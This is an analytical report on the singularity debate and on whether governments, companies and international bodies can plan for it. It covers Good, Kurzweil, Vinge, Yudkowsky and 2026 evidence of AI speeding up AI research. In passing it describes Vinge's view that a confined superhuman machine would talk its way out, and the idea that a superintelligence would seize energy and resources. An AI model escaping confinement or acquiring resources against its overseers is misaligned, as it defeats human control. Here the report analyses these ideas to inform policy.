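# Can present-day institutions plan for a technological singularity?

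## What the singularity claim says and what planning for it would require

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. The idea is about seventy years old, and for most of that time people discussed it on internet forums, in popular books and in science fiction. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) regretted that academics had largely ignored it. Governments, which mostly plan a few years ahead, also had little reason to consider it. That has changed, because companies now use AI to build AI, and some of their leaders say that the singularity has begun. It is now a practical question whether existing governments, companies and international bodies can plan for such an event.

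By late 2026 AI systems were doing a large share of the work of making their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, reports that AI wrote most of the code inside the companies that build it. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, by the company's own count. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.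 METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that figure uncertain, and it judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The Anthropic findings cover only one company, and Anthropic redacted enough of METR's report that outsiders cannot fully check it.

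### From von Neumann's remark to Good's argument

The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that is known only second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled them discussing how the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, since he puts other remarks of von Neumann's in quotation marks but not this one. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. Ulam reports only a trend and a point at which it stops being a guide, without mentioning intelligent machines or proposing a mechanism.

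Ulam also wrote that von Neumann knew history in great detail and projected it forward by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct. Almost as soon as the war was over, von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely, and he was wrong. Ulam does not make the connection, but no function can be continued analytically to an essential singularity, so von Neumann's method would fail at the kind of point Ulam described.

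The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

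Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often leave out this condition. Vinge (1993) quotes it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but objects that a machine of this kind would not be anyone's tool.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument as three premises, so that a critic can see which one to deny:

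1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
3. If there is, AI far beyond any human will follow soon after that.

Good's reasoning about machine designers supports the third premise, but the first two need separate support. Chalmers sets generous deadlines of centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which a critic may doubt. It also does not specify the size of each improvement. Good's reasoning does not exclude a case in which every machine designs a better successor but each gain is half the one before. Intelligence would then keep rising forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Chan and colleagues accordingly devote much of their paper to four frictions that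 could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers run on those computers. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the closest the term "singularity" comes to its mathematical meaning. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

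The most useful part of Chalmers's version for a planner is the qualification that each premise holds "absent defeaters". By defeaters he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether disasters, lack of inclination, or active prevention. For example, a society might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. The conclusion therefore depends partly on what institutions do.

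Writers use "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" loosely. Here, a superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers reserves the term for a system as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI; Chan and colleagues have in mind years of advances compressed into months or less. People could in principle reach superintelligence slowly, without an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays and new chip factories the longest, so a software explosion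 would give the least warning.

### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, complained that people were mixing together three separate ideas about the singularity: that technological change accelerates, that intelligence improves itself in a loop, and that the future beyond superhuman intelligence can't be foreseen. Any of them could be true while the other two are false.

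Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who called the singularity a rupture in human history, claims that technological change accelerates because technology helps to make technology. The recent past therefore understates how much change is coming. This acceleration doesn't require a machine smarter than a person, since human researchers with steadily better tools would be enough. It would make planning harder because technology would change between the drafting of a law and the date it takes effect, and would change more with each new law. But the strong form of the claim would also help planners. In that form, as Yudkowsky describes it, change follows smooth curves, so planners could predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive and draw up a timetable.

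Good's loop could begin after decades of flat progress, because it depends on machines reaching a certain level of skill, not on any earlier trend. Past rates of progress would therefore be a poor guide just when a guide is most needed. The loop would also start in private, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first and no public statistic measures the speed of their research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this as a reason for inviting METR in. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that most of the research happens inside the leading companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast it is going. A government with a sound plan may start it too late because it cannot see that the loop has begun.

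The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge claimed that the future is unforeseeable, which this report calls the prediction barrier. The barrier does not depend on acceleration or a self-improvement loop. A single machine cleverer than any human would be enough to create it, even if people built that machine slowly and it never improved itself. Conversely, a loop might run quickly in a direction that people could foresee, if the machines stayed as docile as Good hoped. If the barrier exists, planners cannot rank actions by their results because they have no idea what the outcomes would be.

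Yudkowsky also observes that the modest versions of the three claims support one another, while the strong versions conflict. Nobody can consistently extend a smooth curve to 2099 and also hold that minds beyond prediction will arrive before then. Each piece of evidence should therefore be applied only to the claims it bears on. METR's finding at Anthropic is evidence about the loop, and some evidence about acceleration, but it is not evidence about whether the world after superintelligence would be intelligible.

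Public use of the word in 2026 did not separate these meanings. In July OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already placed humanity in its "foothills". Shivam pointed out in *AI singularity explained* that they were using the same vocabulary for different positions. In October Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), his reason was that AI had started to contribute to scientific discovery, which is a claim about acceleration and an early loop. Four months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said "We are not there yet" about AI that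 designs its own successor with no human help. The two statements are compatible if Clark meant something weaker by the word.

An institution can act on something measurable, but not on a word used this way. Shivam notes that self-improvement is measurable in principle, but Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test for an intelligence explosion is still future work.

### What counts as planning

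Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can plan for a singularity comes from different pictures of a plan.

A blueprint plan fixes steps in advance based on one expected future. Clark's lecture included an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic economists, in which US output reaches roughly $44 trillion in 2030, nearly 50% more than today. A treasury that committed its 2030 spending on that assumption would be following a blueprint plan, and would face a serious problem if the scenario did not happen.

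A trigger plan sets out in advance what an institution will do if a stated threshold is crossed. Anthropic's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company considers this threshold met when capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI plausibly explains the difference. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR estimates the speedup at 1.9 times, using a slightly different baseline, with a margin of error that extends both below and above two.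 A trigger plan therefore needs someone with the authority to declare that the threshold has been crossed.

Standing capacity means staff, legal powers, information and procedures that are useful whatever happens. One example from Chan and colleagues is to place independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies, and they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. These inspectors would be useful whether an intelligence explosion was fast, slow or never happened.

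These forms of planning can be combined. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare "in advance" and activate the preparations as evidence comes in. Their proposal uses trigger plans that depend on standing capacity. It doesn't rely on a blueprint, so showing that blueprints for a singularity are hopeless would not refute it.

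The institutions in question are legislatures, which pass laws and budgets; executives, which manage emergencies and foreign policy; regulators; international bodies; and AI companies. The companies are on the list because they hold most of the relevant data and make the earliest decisions, including whether to use a new system to help build the next one.

### Three conditions for a workable plan

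To plan for a singularity, an institution would need enough foresight to choose an action, enough time to carry it out, and enough motive and authority to adopt it and keep to it. A plan fails if any of these three requirements is not met. The requirements are this report's own standard for assessing the evidence that follows.

The standard for foresight is deliberately low. An institution only has to know enough to prefer one action to another, not what a superintelligence would do. That may be possible before the point where prediction fails, even if nothing after that point can be predicted.

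The relevant time runs from the first sign that decision-makers would believe until the measure works. Chan and colleagues observe that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. If an intelligence explosion compresses years of progress into months, anything an institution has not built beforehand will probably be ready only after the explosion.

Whether institutions have the motive and authority to prepare has little to do with the machines themselves. Preparing means spending money and giving up an advantage now, while the benefits go to a later officeholder or to a rival that did not hold back. In September 2026, while METR was measuring how much Anthropic had sped up, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading AI companies to slow down together. Such a call is not binding, even on the several rival companies that supported it. President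 Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with him.

How demanding each condition is depends on the form of plan. A blueprint requires the most foresight. A trigger plan requires less, but there must be time between the crossing of the threshold and the harm, and someone must be able to overrule those who would profit from continuing. Standing capacity requires the least foresight but perhaps the strongest motive, because a legislature has to fund inspectors years before anyone can tell it what they will find. Institutions also differ in which conditions they can meet. An AI company may see the loop closing months before a parliament learns of it from the news, but the parliament has authority over the company's competitors and the company does not.

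## Kurzweil's argument for a rupture in human history

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, arrived at the idea of the singularity while trying to plan his inventions. Products take years to develop, so he wanted to design each one for the world in which he would finish it. In *celebrating*, a set of older essays he reissued, Kurzweil (2020) writes that inventors fail mostly because of bad timing, even when they can get the device to work. He therefore collected data on how fast technologies improve. From these data he developed a theory of history, which he set out in *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) and expanded in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). The theory is the strong form of the acceleration claim. If he is right, planners can forecast the trend for decades, but change will eventually become too fast for them to keep up.

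### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory centers on feedback, in which people use each generation of tools to create the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next design. Kurzweil sees the same feedback in biology, where DNA kept a record of what earlier evolution had produced. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand. He treats technology as a faster continuation of that process.

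Kurzweil argues that computing can keep growing exponentially even though no single method does so for long. In his account, each method follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. A maturing method also creates pressure to find a successor, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to the integrated circuit. In 2001 he expected the fifth to run out by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

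Kurzweil argues that spending creates a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, including on research, so the rate of growth itself rises.

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters fail to foresee this rupture because they hold an "intuitive linear" view. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people project the pace they have just experienced. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, includes his favourite example, the human genome. He recalls biochemists who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the whole to take a century or more. The project finished within its planned fifteen years. Thirteen annual doublings are enough to turn one ten-thousandth into nearly the whole. He also warns against the opposite mistake, citing investors in the late 1990s who recognised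 that internet use was growing exponentially but priced shares as if the growth would be instantaneous.

### The model in symbols

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

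V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so W = W₀e^(abt). This is an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time.

The data did not fit that. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. He therefore brought in N, the amount spent on computing, and let it grow exponentially too, as N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times computing power:

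dW/dt = bNV = abN₀e^(gt)W

W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This has an exponential inside the exponent, which he calls double exponential growth. (The formula printed in the 2001 essay works out to something slower, with t² in the exponent. The equations described in the book's appendix do lead to the double exponential.)

The second exponential shortens the doubling time only gradually. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and fourteen months in 2000. If the curve is extended, the doubling time falls to eight months in 2045 and four months in 2100. Computing would be growing extremely fast by mid-century, but no single year on the curve stands out from those around it.

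### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known number in the argument is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress. The unit is the progress made in one year at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so t years after 2000 it stands at 2^(t/10). The total for the century is the area under that curve:

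∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800

Kurzweil says that the first hundred years of progress will take 25 calendar years. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, they would take about 30 years, which is the value of T that solves (10/ln 2)(2^(T/10) − 1) = 100.

Both gaps probably arise because he credited each decade with the rate of progress reached at its end. The century's total is then 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The first decade contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the next five years, at eight times the original rate, another 40, so 100 years of progress take exactly 25 calendar years. He may instead have allowed for some shortening of the doubling time, since he says that the acceleration is itself accelerating. A doubling time of nine and a half years would alone bring the total to about 20,000. The discrepancy hardly affects his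 case, because 14,800 years of progress in a century would be just as strange.

A bigger problem is that, unlike computing speed, progress in general has no unit of measurement. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, works out what a steady ten-year doubling implies. Each decade brings as much progress as all earlier time put together, so the years from 1992 to 2002 would match everything from 1,000,000 BC to 1992. Kurzweil can answer that doublings used to take longer, which would add to the total for the distant past, but the problem remains for the recent past. In the 2005 version, he puts the whole twentieth century at 20 years of progress, and the calculation behind that number assigns ten of those years to the 1990s. The decade that brought the web would then equal the previous nine combined, including the invention of the airplane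 and the personal computer.

The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects to a different passage. In *The Six Epochs*, twenty years' worth of progress takes fourteen calendar years from 2000, and the next twenty years' worth takes seven. Bess argues that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if it is taken literally and extended. If each block took half as long as the last, infinitely many would indeed fit in before 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the first four blocks take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time grows without limit as more are added. Bess's objection therefore applies to the passage's loose wording but not to the model itself.

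### What Kurzweil means by a rupture

Kurzweil calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He denies that this means growth becomes infinite or that nobody can know anything about what follows, though readers often take it that way.

Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that, mathematically, there is no discontinuity. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* considers an alternative in which knowledge feeds back on itself more strongly, with dW/dt = W². The solution, W = 1/(T − t), reaches infinity at a finite time T, as happens with any exponent above one. Kurzweil rejects these equations because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because the historical data look to him like a double exponential. He estimates that the universe could support at most around 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Still, a modest change in the assumed feedback would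 turn his finite rupture into a true mathematical singularity, and one century of computing data is weak evidence for choosing between them.

So the break exists only from the point of view of people whose minds are unenhanced. Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a million times faster than people do now, fitting more than a century of thought into an hour. An unenhanced person could not keep up with them, but someone whose own mind had merged with the machines could. Kurzweil expected the merger to come through nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, which would enter the brain through its capillaries from around 2030.

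Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, needs the same qualification, because an exponential has no knee. Shifting 2^t left by ten units is the same as multiplying it by 1,024, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled. The bend seems to fall shortly before 2010 on a chart that ends in 2010, and shortly before 2050 on one that ends in 2050. In Kurzweil's own parable, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. That story has a critical moment because the lake has a fixed size. For the rupture, the equivalent limit would be something like the speed at which people can read, decide and agree, and Kurzweil's equations contain no term for that.

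*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay published at the University of Southern California, reports that Kurzweil has nevertheless repeatedly promised that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a human can. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He calculates that if he has underestimated the brain's complexity by a factor of a thousand, machines will match its computing power only about nine years later than he predicted. An underestimate by a factor of a billion would mean a delay of 24 years. He concedes that this computing power would not by itself produce intelligence, and for the software he relied mainly on copying the brain's design.

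Kurzweil rejects Vinge's claim that people cannot predict what happens after the Singularity. He thinks people can think abstractly enough to make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity", just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one. He admits that this is hard, and says that in the 1980s he himself could not see past the arrival of superhuman machines.

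Kurzweil's further claims vary widely in how well they are supported. His prediction that most thinking will happen outside biological brains by 2099 follows from his curves, if they hold. He also says that superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants to people who stay unenhanced, and that the new civilisation will remain human, but no curve supports either claim. Both concern what the machines will want, which Good left open when he made docility a condition of his argument. A government would care far more about these two claims than about the number of calculations per second.

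### How well the law holds up

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration over billions of years is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. Critics suspect that he chose milestones that fit this pattern. He replies that fifteen lists, drawn from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis condensed the lists into 28 clusters of events and also found the acceleration.

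This reply addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil's personal taste produced the line, although two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own. It does not address the compilers' shared bias towards remembering recent events in finer detail. At both ends of the line, the gap to the next event is also roughly half the age of the event. The chart puts two billion years between the origin of life and cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the web. If gaps always shrink in proportion to age, they reach zero on the day someone draws the chart. A Victorian using the same method, with the railway and the telegraph as the latest milestones, would probably have found history accelerating towards 1900.

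The data on particular technologies are better because they have units, but they are open to the complaint that Kurzweil selected favourable cases. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, one participant points to transport, where decades of extremely rapid progress gave way to decades of stagnation. If Kurzweil replied that transport is between S-curves, no stall could ever count against his law, however long it lasted, and a planner could not use the law to tell a pause from an end. His claim that a new method always takes over generalises from fields where one did. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* makes a related complaint, that one of the books mentions nanotubes and quantum computing without explaining how anyone would get to the next stage. The reviewer lost patience at a footnote that extrapolates from engineering at the nanometre scale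 in 2032 to the picometre scale, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom, in 2072.

A more serious difficulty concerns the constant b in Kurzweil's equations. He assumes that a unit of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as early on. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined research productivity in several industries and found it falling. Doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Suppose, then, that the gain from each unit of research shrinks as knowledge W grows, so that dW/dt = kW^(1−β), with β between 0 and 1. Knowledge then grows only as a power of time, such as t² when β is one half. If spending rises exponentially at rate g, knowledge again grows exponentially, as e^(gt/β), but that growth comes from the spending and would fade once budgets levelled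 off.

Long exponential growth in computing is consistent with either account, and Kurzweil can fairly reply that rising spending was always part of his law. But spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever, nor can the number of human researchers grow faster than the population. His law can therefore continue to hold only if machines take over as the source of research effort, as he expected they would. What happens after that depends on whether machine research effort grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

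It is also uncertain whether rapid growth in computing will speed up the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked in economic statistics for signs that this was about to happen. He reasoned that growth in computing can raise overall growth if information readily replaces other inputs and goods, but that otherwise the slow-growing parts of the economy hold it back. Taken together, his tests suggested that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are weak evidence about the next few years, but the tests can be repeated with new data. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) adds that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. He also argues that bottlenecks and physical limits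 make sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs better evidence than its supporters have given.

Kurzweil responds to such doubts in general terms. He thinks the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded" and that physical limits will not constrain it this century. He also sees "scientist's pessimism" in some specialists, who focus too closely on today's difficulties to allow for future tools. The sequencing of the human genome supports him on this last point. But his arguments don't address the measured fall in research productivity, which already reflects the combined effect of tools and difficulties.

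### What follows for planning

If the law holds, a firm can estimate what a thousand dollars of computing will buy in five years and start designing for it now. A health ministry could have done the same for the cost of sequencing a genome. Kurzweil makes an exception for software, where a single better algorithm can match years of hardware improvement and nobody can predict when it will arrive. He could set this exception aside in 2005 because his forecasts did not rely on software advances. It matters more now that AI is speeding up AI research, since much of that research is software work.

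Plans that assume a constant pace of change would fail, and Kurzweil makes the same criticism of pension projections and share prices. If the pace doubles every decade, as he claims, the change that filled a four-year term of office in 2000 would take about six months at the 2030 rate and about six weeks at the 2050 rate. On his account, institutions would run out of time to respond long before they lost the ability to foresee change, because a legislature could know about the acceleration decades ahead and still be unable to deliberate in six weeks.

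Kurzweil writes that technology will eventually "literally get out of our control" and that the belief that people can switch it off is an illusion. His remedy is for people to merge with the machines, so that those who govern can think as fast as the technology they govern. This requires both AI and brain nanobots to arrive on schedule. If AI advances quickly and the nanobots do not, legislators, regulators and chief executives will all have to govern it with unenhanced brains.

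Kurzweil did propose policies, mostly in an argument with Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his anxiety about new technology to meeting Kurzweil in 1998. He came to fear that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species, and called for people to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise + Peril* that these developments were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

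Kurzweil partly agreed with Joy and often defended him against critics who thought the dangers were a century away, since he calculated that a century of progress would take 25 years. He says they disagree about how broad a ban can be. He thinks giving up a whole field is impossible, because miniaturisation leads to nanotechnology and thousands of unconnected projects are heading there. He also argues that a broad ban would abandon people with diseases that the research might cure, and would drive the work underground, leaving the expertise with those least likely to use it responsibly.

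Kurzweil supports giving up narrow, clearly defined kinds of technology. One example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which researchers agree not to build physical devices that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another is a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, so that any replicator would have to get its code from a secure central server, which could withhold it. He would add oversight by regulatory bodies, computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and technical defences that work like an immune system against each new threat.

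Kurzweil's test case for the defences is the computer virus. People feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus measures have kept the damage to a small fraction of the networks' benefits. He anticipates the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replies that society would respond much more forcefully to something lethal. But engineers improved antivirus software by trial and error, studying each attack after it happened. With a self-replicating weapon, they might not get a second attempt, however forcefully society responded to the first attack.

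Most of these proposals would create standing capacity to deal with nanobots and engineered pathogens. Kurzweil proposes no comparable limit on the growth of machine intelligence because, he argues, each small advance is profitable and stopping them all would mean repealing capitalism. Chalmers listed active prevention among the things that could defeat a singularity, but Kurzweil thinks no institution can halt the process, which would leave his regulators to manage its side effects.

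## Whether planning requires knowing what comes after

Kurzweil thought people could describe life after the Singularity in broad terms, while Vinge thought extrapolation would stop working at that point. If Vinge was right, institutions would be planning for something they could not picture, but they might still have good reasons to prefer some actions to others. People buy fire insurance, for example, without knowing which room will burn. However, insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and nobody has that kind of record for a singularity.

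### Vinge's argument for a prediction barrier

Vinge first met the problem as a writer, when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He tried a similar story, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, a reference article on the LessWrong forum, reproduces Vinge's account of the episode. He concluded that extrapolation breaks down whenever a writer introduces minds greater than his own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he reported that other science fiction writers felt the same "opaque wall across the future". They had once set such wonders millions of years ahead, but now the wall seemed close.

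The 1993 essay turns this difficulty into a general claim. Vinge did not set it out formally, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds, and no longer people, will then drive progress, and will do so much faster.
3. Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent as that mind.
4. Therefore people cannot predict the course of events once such minds exist.

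The conclusion that planning is futile also requires the premise, which Vinge does not state, that people can plan only for what they can predict.

Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would then speed up. Natural selection tests each design by letting animals live or die, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments even faster would bring about an era as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

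The argument depends mostly on the claim that prediction requires equal intelligence, which Vinge supports mainly with comparisons to rabbits and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky makes the claim more precise with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them reliably. This reasoning is close to a proof for individual moves.

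Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, and the barrier concerns only the second. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, like the speeded-up scientists Kurzweil imagined. A person with enough time could follow its reasoning afterwards. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that thinks in a qualitatively different way. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after experiencing a thousand years of a dog's life, and he evidently doubts it.

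Vinge does not treat the barrier as absolute either. He lists human extinction as a possible outcome, expects the new minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and imagines them copying and merging parts of themselves. He also thinks people can influence what happens, because "we are the initiators" and can set initial conditions. He compares this to starting an avalanche, where a small push matters a great deal but it may be unclear which push is right.

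Vinge is much more definite about bans. He argues that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that outlawing it only ensures someone else gets there first. He also rejects confinement, because a fast-thinking machine would eventually talk its way out, and rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable than a competitor's machine. These predictions are about people before superintelligence arrives, so ordinary evidence can test them despite the barrier to predicting what comes after. If governments enforced a ban for some years, Vinge would be wrong about something that matters to planners, even if he were right about life after superintelligence.

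### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky responds to the barrier by arguing that unpredictable moves can lead to a predictable result. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so his best guess at the next move in any position would be the same for both. He can still predict that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict where the car will stop without being able to predict its turns.

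Chess ratings make it possible to put a number on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated R_A who meets a player rated R_B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A is 400 points stronger, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Actual results come fairly close. In 836 games in which the gap was exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2%, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*. At a gap of 800 points the formula gives 0.99. As the stronger player improves, spectators of fixed ability get worse at guessing the moves and better at guessing the winner.

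Someone can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that will lead there. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue. Suppose a spectator writes down, for every position, the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the spectator has identical expectations of the two players. But the spectator knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and so should suspect that an unlikely move by Deep Blue is a good one, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator should therefore expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

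Yudkowsky is explicit that he can forecast Kasparov's result only because he knows what Kasparov wants. We may not know what a superintelligence running a society would want. We also have no record of earlier societies it has run, whereas a chess rating summarises many earlier games under the same rules. A chess result also includes everything a player cares about. The airport example is closer to politics because the passenger can be sure of arriving and still have no idea whether the driver will speed or hit a cyclist. A government would care a great deal about such side effects.

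A planner who doesn't know a machine's goal can still infer a little. *Vingean uncertainty* describes finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise that the machine moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Almost any goal requires energy and materials, so a superintelligence with unknown goals would probably try to acquire both. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. It gives a government some reason to expect competition over resources if the machine pursues goals consistently, which some critics doubt. That prospect is worrying given the chess case, where the stronger player tends to get what it wants.

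One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that none of this is mysterious, since a thermostat allows the same sort of prediction. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, but the room will stay at 20°C because somebody set the dial. Similarly, how much people can foresee about a machine's effects depends partly on whether engineers can give it a known goal and check that it has that goal. If they can, the outcome might be easier to forecast than that of an ordinary election. Otherwise, Vinge is closer to the truth, and the best time to act is before the machine exists.

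### Acting early and acting late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of acting before a technology exists in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can change a technology cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and change has become slow and expensive. For example, a city council in 1900 could have restricted private cars at little cost, but it had no reason to foresee suburbs, smog or the collapse of the tram network.

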